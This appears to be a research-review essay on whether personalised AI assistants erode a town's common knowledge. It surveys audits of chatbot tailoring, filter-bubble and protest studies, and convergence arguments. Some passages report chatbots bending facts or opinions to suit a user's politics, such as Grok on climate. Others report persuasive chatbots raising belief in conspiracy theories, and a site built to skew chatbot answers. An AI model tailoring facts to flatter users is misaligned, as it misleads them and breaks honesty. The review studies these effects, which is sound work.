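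The advice on how to improve America differed too. With custom instructions, the conservative profile got suggestions for border barriers and term limits for Congress, while the liberal one got suggestions for automatic voter registration and clean energy. All of these suggestions are defensible and none is a false statement, but two people who relied on these lists would want Congress to spend its time on different things.

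The test was very small, with a single answer per profile for most questions. Chatbots' answers also vary from one try to the next and, judging by the paper's figures, this seems to matter. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu measured what share of the distinct words in two answers appeared in both. The conservative and liberal profiles stored in memory had an average overlap of 24%. The two conservative profiles, one in memory and one in custom instructions, had an overlap of 23%. By this crude measure, changing the user's politics made no more difference than changing the feature that stored them. News stories from March 2025 also varied a lot, but with no clear link to the profiles.

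Karadal and Keküllüoğlu sent ChatGPT 20 messages against diversity programmes. It replied with counterarguments and saved none of the messages to memory until they explicitly told it to remember the view.

Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency AI*, ran a much larger test of whether models give different people different facts. They asked 19 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, and repeated this for 100 invented Americans with different ages, jobs and personalities. They scored how similar the facts were across those people, with 1 as the maximum. The average was 0.87, and model scores ranged from 0.79 for Mixtral to 0.91 for Grok 3.

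A score of 0.87 can't be read as 13% of the facts depending on the user, because a model asked twice by the same person would also pick somewhat different facts. The benchmark would need to measure that variation to show how much the user matters. The topic of G7 leaders gives a rough estimate of it, since there is little reason to tell a nurse and a truck driver different things about who governs Canada. That topic scored only 0.90. Most of the others, including abortion, climate change and tariffs, scored between 0.85 and 0.88, so who is asking seems to have little effect.

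The job market was the exception, at 0.79. Facts about jobs change quickly, and some of the variation may be helpful, since a retired person and a student need different facts. But some of it was error. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, told one person that workforce participation among over-55s was rising steadily, and another that it had dropped sharply during the pandemic and then recovered.

Grok 3 gave the most consistent facts of all 19 models. In earlier conversations that Timoneda had saved, it gave strong liberals and conservatives nearly opposite opinions on abortion when it gave any. A model can apparently give different users consistent facts but different opinions. That would be fairly good for the river town, because residents could argue about what to do without first having to settle what had happened.

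### Contradicting itself about facts

Models mostly gave everyone the same answer where there is a strong scientific consensus or moral norm. In Timoneda's audit, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave climate sceptics and believers almost identical accounts of climate change. All six systems condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it. Gemma took a position in only a little over half of its replies to climate sceptics, but when it did, it gave the consensus view.

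Grok 4.3 is the clearest case of a chatbot changing its factual claims for different users. Most of its replies to sceptics accepted that humans cause climate change but played down how serious it is, and about a quarter called the warming mostly natural. Its first answers averaged 9.6 out of 10 when it had no information about the user. Its answers to users who strongly accepted the science averaged only 8.4, so agreement with the user can't explain the whole drop.

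Together with the softened answers about illegal voting, this suggests that a chatbot's factual claims vary when it has room to hedge. It may have that room on questions about the river, because the facts are new and local, the first measurements are unreliable, and no scientific body has issued a consensus statement. These audits mostly asked about national controversies that were well covered in the models' training data, so they may overstate how consistent chatbots would be about a local dispute.

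### From simulated users to real ones

Invented users let researchers change one thing about a user and keep everything else the same, but they are unusually clear about what they think. Bisbee and colleagues therefore regard their results as an upper limit on what would happen in ordinary use. Conversations in WildChat support this, since most of the political ones were short and users rarely set out a consistent view. In several hundred thousand conversations, Bisbee and colleagues found 39 people who called themselves liberal and 3 who called themselves conservative.

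There are also reasons to expect more tailoring in real life. Timoneda's conversations started with no user history, but someone who has used an assistant for a year may have given it a far richer profile than seven messages can. Timoneda also reached the commercial models through their APIs, which leave out the consumer apps' settings and memory. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu tested those features, but on only three accounts.

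Most of the invented users were also partisans, and most of those partisans were American. Nobody has audited what assistants tell users like the mother who can't stand politics or the couple who want to sell their house. The answers they get might differ from the teacher's because they asked for something different, which a helpful assistant is supposed to respond to. An audit that uses the same question for every user can't detect this.

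The results also go out of date. Timoneda ran the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026 and on Grok 4.3 in July. When Grok 3 took a position, it agreed strongly with both sides, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives but no longer with liberals, who got answers between 3.9 and 4.7. An audit that scored refusals as neutral would have missed this change, because both versions then average close to 5. Grok 3 is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the February test. Companies have also replaced most of the other commercial models in these audits.

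None of the audits followed people after they read the answers. The worker and the teacher might talk and find out that their assistants told them different things, or they might not have believed their assistants at all.

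## What did research on filter bubbles find, and does it carry over?

People feared that personalisation would divide them before AI assistants existed, and researchers have tested this on search engines and social media. They found that search results differ little between users and that feeds lean towards each user's politics. Changing a feed for a few weeks or months usually had little effect on polarisation. But the researchers didn't test whether people lose the common reference points they need to act together, and assistants differ from feeds in important ways.

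### Three claims in one

In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein worried about the "Daily Me", a newspaper containing only what its reader had chosen in advance. He argued that a democracy needs people to come across things they wouldn't have chosen and most citizens to have some experiences in common, and that a country full of Daily Mes would have neither. He also feared that like-minded people who talk mainly to each other would drift towards more extreme versions of their views.

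Sunstein described readers who did their own filtering. By the time the activist Eli Pariser wrote *The Filter Bubble* (2011), companies were doing it for them. While BP's well was leaking oil into the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, Pariser asked two friends with similar politics to search Google for "BP". One got investment information and the other got news about the spill. Pariser stressed that people are alone in their bubbles, can't see how the filter works and never chose to enter them.

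Both books combine three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Different content: people see different things.
- Polarisation: people who mostly see what suits them become more extreme, or more hostile to the other side.
- Loss of a common world: people have fewer topics, facts and experiences in common, and so find it harder to deal with problems together.

Any of these can be true without the others. In the river town, the mother who reads about water filters and the couple who read about house prices see different content and have nothing to discuss at a council meeting, but neither has become more extreme or come to dislike the other. A town can also be bitterly split over its factory while everyone reads the same front page. Most of the research covers different content and polarisation, whereas the worry about steerable assistants is mainly about the common world.

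### How much do searches and feeds differ?

Studies found that search engines personalised results less than Pariser's example suggests. Hannak, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, had 200 people run the same Google searches and compared their results with those from fresh accounts. On average, personalisation changed about 12% of the results, and the only causes they could identify were the user's location and being logged in. Haim, Graefe and Brosius (2018), in *Burst of the Filter Bubble?*, created fictional Google News readers with different interests and found only small differences in the stories they were offered. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) cites several other studies of Google and YouTube that found little evidence of filter bubbles. Two neighbours who searched for news of the river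 would probably have seen much the same results.

Feeds differ far more, partly because people have different friends. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) analyzed Facebook's internal data on American adults who used the site in the summer of 2020. They estimated the politics of every friend, page and group, and measured how much of each user's feed came from sources on the user's own side. The median user got 50.4% of their feed from their own side and 14.7% from the opposing side. The rest came from sources without a clear leaning.

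Only about a fifth of Facebook users got more than three quarters of their feed from their own political side, and slightly more than a fifth got a quarter or less. News made up 6.7% of what the median user saw, and political content 6.9%. Most users' feeds therefore leaned toward their own side but were mostly about subjects other than news and politics, which is far from a filter bubble.

But these figures describe the politics of the sources, not whether two people saw the same posts. Two conservatives could each get 80% of their posts from conservatives and still have no posts in common.

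### Does changing a feed change its reader?

Nyhan and colleagues also ran an experiment on polarisation with 23,377 Facebook users who agreed to take part. For three months around the 2020 US election, Facebook ranked posts from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen half. The share of like-minded content fell to 36.2% in their feeds and stayed at 53.7% in the other half's. Much of what replaced it came from sources with no clear leaning, and content from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%.

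The change had no measurable effect on any of eight outcomes, which included hostility towards the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects bigger than 0.12 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues also looked for effects in particular groups, such as people with extreme views or little political knowledge, and found none. People in the treatment group were more likely to react to a like-minded post when they saw one.

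As part of the same project, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched people on Facebook and Instagram from the platforms' algorithms to a feed with the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends. After three months, their polarisation and political knowledge hadn't significantly changed. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, removing reshared posts didn't change people's attitudes either. Meta employees helped with these studies, but Nyhan and colleagues report that the academics had the final say on the analysis and that Meta couldn't block publication.

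Hostile posts do seem to matter a little. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 American users of X. A browser extension rearranged each participant's feed as it loaded. A language model scored political posts on eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile. For a week, some participants had these posts moved much lower in their feeds, while others had extra ones added.

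Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of change in American society. However, both confidence intervals come close to zero, and the final survey was the day after the experiment, so the effect may not have lasted. The effect also came from hostility rather than from matching content to people. Nyhan and colleagues' experiment mostly changed who the posts came from, and the share of uncivil content only fell from 3.15% to 2.81%, which may be why it found no effect.

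Gauthier and colleagues came closest to measuring a public agenda. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between its algorithm and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other for about seven weeks and measured their polarisation, which policy issues they thought most important, and their views on current events.

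| | Began on chronological feed, stayed | Began on chronological feed, switched to algorithm | Began on algorithm, stayed | Began on algorithm, switched to chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

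Switching the algorithm on moved people's priorities and opinions in a conservative direction, and switching it off didn't move them back. Neither change affected polarisation or party loyalty. So a feed can change which problems people care about without making them like the other party any less, and an experiment that only measured polarisation would have missed that effect. The shift seemed to come mostly from Republicans and Independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

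Gauthier and colleagues think the effect didn't reverse because people had started following conservative activists whom the algorithm showed them, and kept following them afterwards. If so, the Facebook experiments may have come too late to detect an effect, because they removed its possible cause from people who had often used the site for years. Another possible explanation for the lack of reversal is that the users who had originally chosen the chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample, were different kinds of people and reacted differently. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that their results depended on how long people had been on Facebook, which is some evidence against the idea that the experiments came too late.

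### The common world is still untested

All these experiments compared one personal feed with another. Even a chronological feed is personal, because it shows posts from accounts the user picked. None of the researchers gave everyone the same posts, so they couldn't see what happens when people lose a common feed.

Randomly assigning individuals wouldn't show whether personalisation makes it harder for people to act together. Suppose a whole town reads the same local paper, and researchers replace one resident's copy with a personal one. She might miss the notice about a council hearing, but the hearing would go ahead and a neighbour might mention it to her. If researchers replaced everyone's copy, residents could no longer assume that others had read about the hearing, and fewer might risk speaking at it. To measure that effect, researchers would have to give personal papers to some towns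 and a common paper to others, then compare attendance at the hearings. The null results on polarisation can't be used to predict what such a test would find.

The posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 for those from the chronological feed. Posts that popular have reached a lot of people, so the algorithm may well have given users more posts in common, which is the opposite of what Pariser feared. But Gauthier and colleagues didn't report how many posts any two users had both seen. The algorithm also cut the share of posts from news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3% and raised the share from entertainment accounts from 42.4% to 51.6%. Two neighbours on X might therefore have seen the same entertainment posts but both missed a news report about the river.

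### Connecting people is different from choosing what they see

Economists have studied protest, which is closer to the question of joint action, by comparing whole places. But these studies are about whether people can reach each other, not what a platform selects for them.

*Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) compared 625 Russian cities to see whether the protests that followed a fraudulent parliamentary election in December 2011 were more likely where more people used VK, the country's largest social network. A simple comparison could mislead, because cities with many VK users may differ in other ways. But VK's founder, Pavel Durov, launched it among his fellow students at Saint Petersburg State University. Cities that happened to send more students there in Durov's years got a head start on VK, because the students' friends and relatives joined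 early. Cities that sent more students a few years earlier or later got no such head start.

Using this accident of history, Enikolopov and colleagues estimated that 10% more VK users in a city made a protest 4.6 percentage points more likely and increased the number of protesters by 19%. VK seems to have done this by helping people who were already unhappy to organise. Activists set up a VK group for almost every city that had a protest, and people used these groups to arrange the details. The researchers found no sign that VK increased protests by turning people against the government. Support for the government was higher where VK was more popular, and in a survey weeks before the election, people in those cities were less likely to say they were ready to protest.

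Some Russians used Facebook instead. For a given total number of users, cities where people were more evenly divided between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, though the effect was statistically significant only in larger cities. News of the fraud was widespread on both networks, so Enikolopov and colleagues conclude that the split made it harder for people to coordinate, not to find out what had happened. This finding should worry the river town most, because it means people can all know that something is wrong and still do less about it when they aren't in the same place to talk.

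The size of the VK effect is less certain than it appears from these numbers. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023), in *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”*, reported that they had used wrong coordinates for 58 of the cities. Their analysis controlled for each city's distance from Moscow and from Saint Petersburg. With the correct coordinates, the two distances were almost perfectly correlated, and the link between student numbers and VK use became far too weak to support the estimates. The standard measure of that link's strength fell from about 11 to 0.7, and economists usually want at least 10.

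They argue that this is a technical problem caused by controlling for two nearly identical distances. The results come back when they drop either distance or replace both with driving distances. That is a reasonable defence, since there is little point in controlling for almost the same thing twice. But they chose the fix after seeing the problem, so the conclusion that VK helped people protest is safer than the exact numbers. *Social media and protest participation* (2023) also cautions that the 2011 protests took the Russian government by surprise, and that a government which expects protests can censor or manipulate social media.

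Mobile phones had a similar effect in Africa. In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2020) combined maps of mobile coverage with records of protests across the continent from 1998 to 2012. Lightning damages phone equipment, so coverage spread more slowly in places with more storms, and they used this difference to separate the effect of phones from that of wealth or city life. In their summary for Microeconomic Insights, also titled *Liberation Technology*, they report that phones increased protests only during economic downturns. When growth fell by about four percentage points, protests per person rose by 8–23% more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none. They attribute about half of the effect to better information and half to better coordination.

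Most of these phones could only call and text, with no feed or algorithm, and they still helped people organise. Social media platforms connect people too, but they also choose what each person sees, so the finding that VK led to protests is compatible with the finding that changes to Facebook's feed had little effect on attitudes.

An assistant that answers one person's questions selects information for that person but doesn't connect them with other people. Residents lose nothing if they keep calling each other and reading the same group chat. The danger is that they will ask their assistants about the river instead of asking each other. If everyone did that, the town would be an extreme version of the divided Russian cities, with a separate network for each resident. But nobody has measured how often people replace a conversation with a neighbour in this way, and an assistant could also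 suggest that they talk to each other.

### What carries over to assistants

The null results on polarisation are somewhat less reassuring for assistants, because a feed selects from existing posts while an assistant writes a new answer. When Facebook showed people less from their own side, it could replace those posts only with others from their friends, pages and groups. An assistant can write the factory worker an argument that fits his doubts exactly. It can just as easily write the best case against the factory if he asks, so more tailoring is possible but not inevitable.

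The difference is more serious for the common world. If the retired teacher sees an alarming post about the river, she can forward it to the factory worker, and other people can correct it in the replies. The post also has an author whose motives readers can question. Nobody else can correct her assistant's answer until she shares it, because it exists only in her conversation.

Feeds also show how other people react, which can make users angrier, as the posts in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment did. An assistant normally answers without showing other people's angry reactions. In this respect, the null results on polarisation are more reassuring for assistants than for feeds, although a sycophantic assistant can still encourage a user's anger.

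The same reactions are useful to people who want to act together. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026), a theoretical paper, contrasts city squares, where everyone sees that everyone else is watching, with personalised feeds, where they don't. The contrast is a bit too sharp, because a post about the river with 400 likes from local people shows each reader that many neighbours have seen it and care. Readers don't know exactly who saw the post, so the count isn't quite a public signal, but it is much more useful than no signal. An assistant's answer usually comes with no such count, so any reassurance that feeds offered about the common world is weaker for assistants.

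Assistants mostly answer what people ask, while feeds show them things they didn't ask for, so someone who never asks an assistant about politics will get few slanted political answers. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that their experiment found no effect partly because politics made up so little of people's feeds. Politics may come up just as rarely with an assistant, which makes a large effect on polarisation less likely. But people ask a question because they want an answer, so they may give the answer more attention than they give one of the 267 items that the average person in the experiment's control group saw on Facebook each day.

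The effect on the common world goes the other way. Sunstein wanted people to come across things they hadn't chosen, and feeds still show them some. The couple selling their house might scroll past a notice of the council hearing while looking at photos of a friend's baby. If they ask an assistant only about timing the sale, it is unlikely to mention the hearing. An assistant that sent unrequested daily briefings would be more like a feed, and whether it included the hearing would depend on how its developers designed it.

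Nyhan and colleagues' other explanation is that most people get only a small part of their information from Facebook, alongside television, friends and other websites. This explanation applies to assistants only while people use them as one source among many. If people come to use one assistant for search, news and advice, tailoring could affect most of what they read, and the Facebook results would be a poor guide to its effects.

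The asymmetry on X also matters for future studies. If tailored answers lead people to trust certain outlets or care about certain problems, those habits may remain after someone turns the tailoring off. An experiment that turns it off for people who have used a tuned assistant for years could therefore find no effect, even if the tailoring had changed them. A more informative experiment would start with new users and turn the tailoring on for everyone in some towns and nobody in others.

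## Do chatbots pull people's beliefs together instead?

Some writers expect chatbots to bring people's beliefs closer together, the opposite of what Bergstrom and Ogbunu fear, and to undo some of the damage these writers blame on social media. The evidence supports them fairly well on factual questions that experts have settled, but much less well on opinions and priorities. The evidence is also compatible with the tailoring that the audits found.

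### The argument for convergence

In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews classes chatbots as a converging medium, which makes people's pictures of reality more alike, and social media as a diverging medium, which makes them more varied. He groups chatbots with American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were showing one of three newscasts. He groups social media with the printing press, which helped Protestants spread their ideas and let readers compare texts that contradicted each other.

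Matthews's main example is a US immigration agent's fatal shooting of a driver, Renee Good, in Minneapolis. Elon Musk claimed that she had tried to run people over. When X users asked Musk's own chatbot, Grok, its answer was that she hadn't. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini give similar answers.

The philosopher Dan Williams built on this in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, an essay of 3 March 2026. He argues that social media took influence away from experts and editors and gave it to ideas they had kept out, including conspiracy theories and quack science. His central claim is that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). He calls them a "technocratising" force, a word that Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces to him.

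Matthews thinks people's beliefs will move closer to each other, and Williams thinks they will move closer to those of experts. These two changes usually happen together, but one can happen without the other. If only the liberal half of a town came to accept what experts say about its river, the town would be better informed but more divided.

Chatbots from rival companies tend to agree partly because they learn from much the same text. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* adds that newspapers and academic publishers make up a far larger share of the training data than of the internet, and that developers then train models to stay close to mainstream expert opinion. Training a leading model is also so expensive that few companies do it, and researchers move between them. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion users a week, according to Kotran (2026) in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*.

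AI companies also have commercial reasons to make their models accurate. Social media companies make money from attention whether or not posts are true, but AI companies want to sell to businesses. As Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) points out, no law firm will pay for entertaining but inaccurate summaries of case law. A company could try to make its model rigorous for business users and biased for everyone else, but this is hard in practice. In 2025, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI had to reverse many of the changes.

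Finally, chatbots can keep explaining and answering follow-up questions after most experts would lose patience. Because the conversation is private, users can also change their minds without losing face.

The commercial argument applies more to factual accuracy than to emphasis. A law firm will notice an invented court case, but it has no reason to care whether the same model starts an answer about a river with water filters or with a council meeting. Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, admits that it rests mostly on his own experience of using chatbots.

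### Nudges towards two different centres

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (March 2026), the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch used simulated users to test whether chatbots pull people's beliefs together. He took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, and had each chatbot discuss each topic several times. Hvylya reports that half of the simulated users came with no information about their politics and half had personas based on real Americans' beliefs. Burn-Murdoch matched users to chatbots using YouGov data on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer.

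All the chatbots moved people away from the most extreme positions. Grok pulled towards the centre-right, so it moved most users to the right but hardline conservatives towards the centre. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled towards the centre-left, so they moved most users slightly to the left but people on the far left towards the centre. On average, hardliners on both sides became more moderate even when the chatbot had information about their politics. The chatbots also almost never agreed with claims about rigged elections or a link between vaccines and autism, which are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

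But chatbots could bring the extremes closer together while creating small differences between people who used to agree. In an invented example, views run from −10 on the left to 10 on the right, GPT moves its users a tenth of the way to −2, and Grok moves its users a tenth of the way to 2. A GPT user at −8 and a Grok user at 8 end up at −7.4 and 7.4, so the gap between them shrinks from 16 to 14.8. If both start at 0 instead, they end up at −0.2 and 0.2.

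Language models also aren't very good at playing survey respondents. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models' answers to a survey with real people's answers. The models predicted subgroups' views poorly, and their answers depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Salford had six leading models vote in a British by-election on behalf of 42,265 simulated residents. Four predicted a win for Reform UK, but Labour won easily. The models also disagreed widely with each other, although they had the same information about the same voters.

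Chatbots may hardly change real people's beliefs. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, one openly persuasive conversation changed attitudes by the equivalent of 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no policy question, compared with 1 point for eight weeks of arguments slipped into ordinary chats. Burn-Murdoch's nudges are probably more like the slipped-in arguments, so any convergence they cause is likely to be slow.

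### Correcting false beliefs

Chatbots have larger effects when the conversation is about the false belief itself. Vox cites a 2024 study in which people who believed conspiracy theories debated them at length with a chatbot and durably revised their beliefs. In other studies, talking to a chatbot about climate change or vaccine safety made people less sceptical of the scientific consensus.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found no consistent sign that the truth has an advantage in these conversations. In their experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot instructed to argue either for it or against it. The chatbots could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy also rated the chatbot as more informative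 and trusted AI more.

Other results were more encouraging. Arguments against a conspiracy theory caused more large changes of mind than arguments for it, and a later correction reversed the effect of the arguments for it. Models instructed to give only accurate information were far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. So how strongly chatbots pull people towards accurate beliefs depends a great deal on how companies set them up.

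Participants also wrote mock social media posts. Hearing the case against a conspiracy theory improved these posts a lot, while hearing the case for it had little effect. If the same happens in real life, corrections may spread beyond private conversations more readily than falsehoods.

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) examines about 1.67 million public requests on X for Grok or Perplexity to check a claim. The two chatbots usually agreed and rarely differed strongly. They agreed with professional fact-checkers 55–58% of the time, while fact-checkers agreed with each other 64% of the time. But when people knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions split along party lines, which didn't happen with Perplexity. Republicans were also more likely to ask Grok, and Democrats to ask Perplexity. Two chatbots can therefore give the same answer without settling an argument,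 because each side may trust a different one.

Tappin (2026) argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the benefit of a chatbot also depends on what it replaces. For example, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* found no advantage over a web search, though UK AISI, the British government institute behind the study, reports that people learned from chatbots even when the chatbots were instructed to be persuasive. The factory worker's beliefs may move closer to his neighbours' if he asks a chatbot about the river instead of scrolling through furious posts, but they may move further away if he asks it instead of reading the local paper that they all read.

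### How alike are different models' answers?

If Matthews is right, rival chatbots should give similar answers, and on open-ended requests they seem to. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 100 requests that had no single right answer, and collected 50 responses to each from every model. The average similarity in meaning between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, most responses compared it to a river. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

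These scores may exaggerate the effect. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the original study compared the scores only with those for answers to unrelated requests, which have little in common. They looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, which the original study had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so some convergence remained, but neither study had human answers for comparison.

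In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), most pairs of models resembled each other more than pairs of people did. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) is closer to the question of a public agenda, because it studied which parts of a text models and people pick out. It compared the sentences that readers had highlighted for their own purposes in 120 web documents with the sentences that 18 models chose. The typical pair of models agreed 2.3 times as much as readers did. Newer models agreed more, with a score of 0.178 for two models from 2026 and 0.056 for two from 2024. If everyone in the river town had a default assistant summarise a report on the water, they might notice the same parts of it more often than if they had read it themselves.

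Default answers about politics are also fairly similar, with one exception. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. Five of the models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, while the sixth, Grok, differed clearly on migration, crime and gender.

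### How convergence and tailoring can both be real

Jiang and colleagues compared different models' answers to the same prompt, with no information about the user, while the audits of tailoring compared one model's answers to different users. So rival chatbots could give nearly identical answers by default and still all adapt their answers to each user.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a field audit from the Algorithms+Elections Project, gives a better idea of how much this happens to real users. Just before the 2026 US midterm elections, Princeton researchers had 160 people in five states put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer's slant from −3 (favours Democrats) to 3 (favours Republicans). With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations,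 or roughly a tenth of a point. ChatGPT recommended a vote outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Its sources and tone didn't differ much, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised.

These results are preliminary, but they suggest that tailoring is much weaker for real users than for the outspoken partisans in earlier audits. They also fit the idea that factual claims converge while framing varies. That is only partly reassuring, because a public agenda depends heavily on what gets emphasized.

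Tailored answers can bring people closer together. Suppose the factory worker is certain that the factory is not to blame, and the retired teacher is certain that it is. The worker reads that the factory may not be the source but that the measurements are worrying. The teacher reads that the factory is the most likely source but that nobody has proved it. This would correctly count as tailoring in an audit, because the two answers differ. Burn-Murdoch would also be right to count it as moderation, because each answer is less extreme than its reader's view.

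Averages can also hide people who move the other way. If 90 residents out of 100 move one point closer to the middle of a scale and 10 move four points further from it, the average resident still moves half a point closer. The 10 might be heavy users whose assistants have adapted to them for years. Matthews suspects, though he admits he isn't sure, that extreme divergence affects only a minority who have given a chatbot a lot of context, and that quick questions without much context will matter more for society. That minority could grow, because memory builds up context without any effort from the user. A town would also struggle more if the minority were the people who usually organise its meetings.

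Averages across topics can mislead too. Kaufman, Rahwan and Zaki (2025) compared 31 language models with legislators, judges and American voters. The models' overall lean was small because their extreme views on particular topics cancelled each other out. A chatbot that looks moderate on average could therefore pull people strongly in one direction on the issue a town has to settle.

### What similar beliefs would do for the town

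If every assistant in the river town said that the factory was probably poisoning the river, residents could go straight to discussing what to do. But they might not know that their neighbours had heard the same thing, so it would not necessarily be common knowledge. Because the factory worker talks to his assistant in private, he can change his mind without losing face, but his neighbours can't see that he has and may still assume that he will defend his employer.

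Residents could partly make up for this by assuming that everyone else's assistant gives the same answer. In the survey for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 62% of Britons who had used chatbots for political information thought the chatbots were neutral, so some people may already assume that others get the same answer.

Convergence may also be less reliable on local questions, where an assistant depends on what it can find online. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes tests by the Washington Post in which ChatGPT cited one obscure website, the Ballot Brief, in 22% of its answers about the US election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. One man runs the site, which he built with AI to influence chatbots' answers. If the factory published the only detailed web page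 about the river, all the assistants in town might give the same wrong answer.

Agreement could even make the town less likely to act. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), which summarizes research on six chatbots, reports that they backed an existing policy about 70% of the time, but only about 34% of the time when the question presented the same trade-off as new. With that bias, every assistant in town might advise against a new limit on what the factory can release.

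Experts are sometimes wrong too, and Williams warns that it could be dangerous if fewer people held different views. Matthews gives the example of CBS, which in 1961 fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation in the South. The three television networks of that era gave Americans a common picture of the news, but they also made it harder to put some problems on the public agenda. The river town could also run short of ideas if every assistant suggests the same ways to clean up the water. That would be easier to fix, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts make models' answers more varied.

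### Defaults can change

Much of the evidence for convergence describes how a few companies currently set up their models, and partisan versions are cheap to make. According to *How Chatbots became Political*, the researcher David Rozado trained GPT-3.5 on partisan sources to make a LeftWingGPT and a RightWingGPT for about $2,000. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, Renée DiResta describes spending a few hours with the AI search tool on Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and finding that it cited almost only right-leaning outlets such as Fox and The Epoch Times.

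Partisan chatbots can also persuade people on the other side. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. But few Trump voters would choose to talk to such a chatbot outside an experiment. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits. If so, people who like partisan news may pick partisan chatbots, and everyone else may stay with the defaults.

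People could get different answers from a steerable assistant without switching products. The Argument replies that even if billions of people get different answers, a handful of companies will still control the models. That control gives the companies a lot of power over what assistants will say, but it doesn't help neighbours coordinate if the same model gives each a different answer.

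## Why does acting together need common knowledge?

People who will act only if others act too have to predict what the others will do, which is hard to do from facts that each person learned privately. Game theorists have worked out how hard, and their results support part of the worry about steerable assistants, because more accurate private advice can leave a group unable to act together. But people can coordinate with much less than full common knowledge, private advice sometimes makes joint action more certain, and a shared message can do harm.

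### When does shared knowledge become common?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits David Lewis with the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge, in his 1969 book *Convention*. In Lewis's account, common knowledge starts from a public event, such as a siren that the whole town hears. The siren gives everyone reason to think that something is wrong with the river and that everyone else heard it too. That one event is enough to justify every further step of "she knows that I know".

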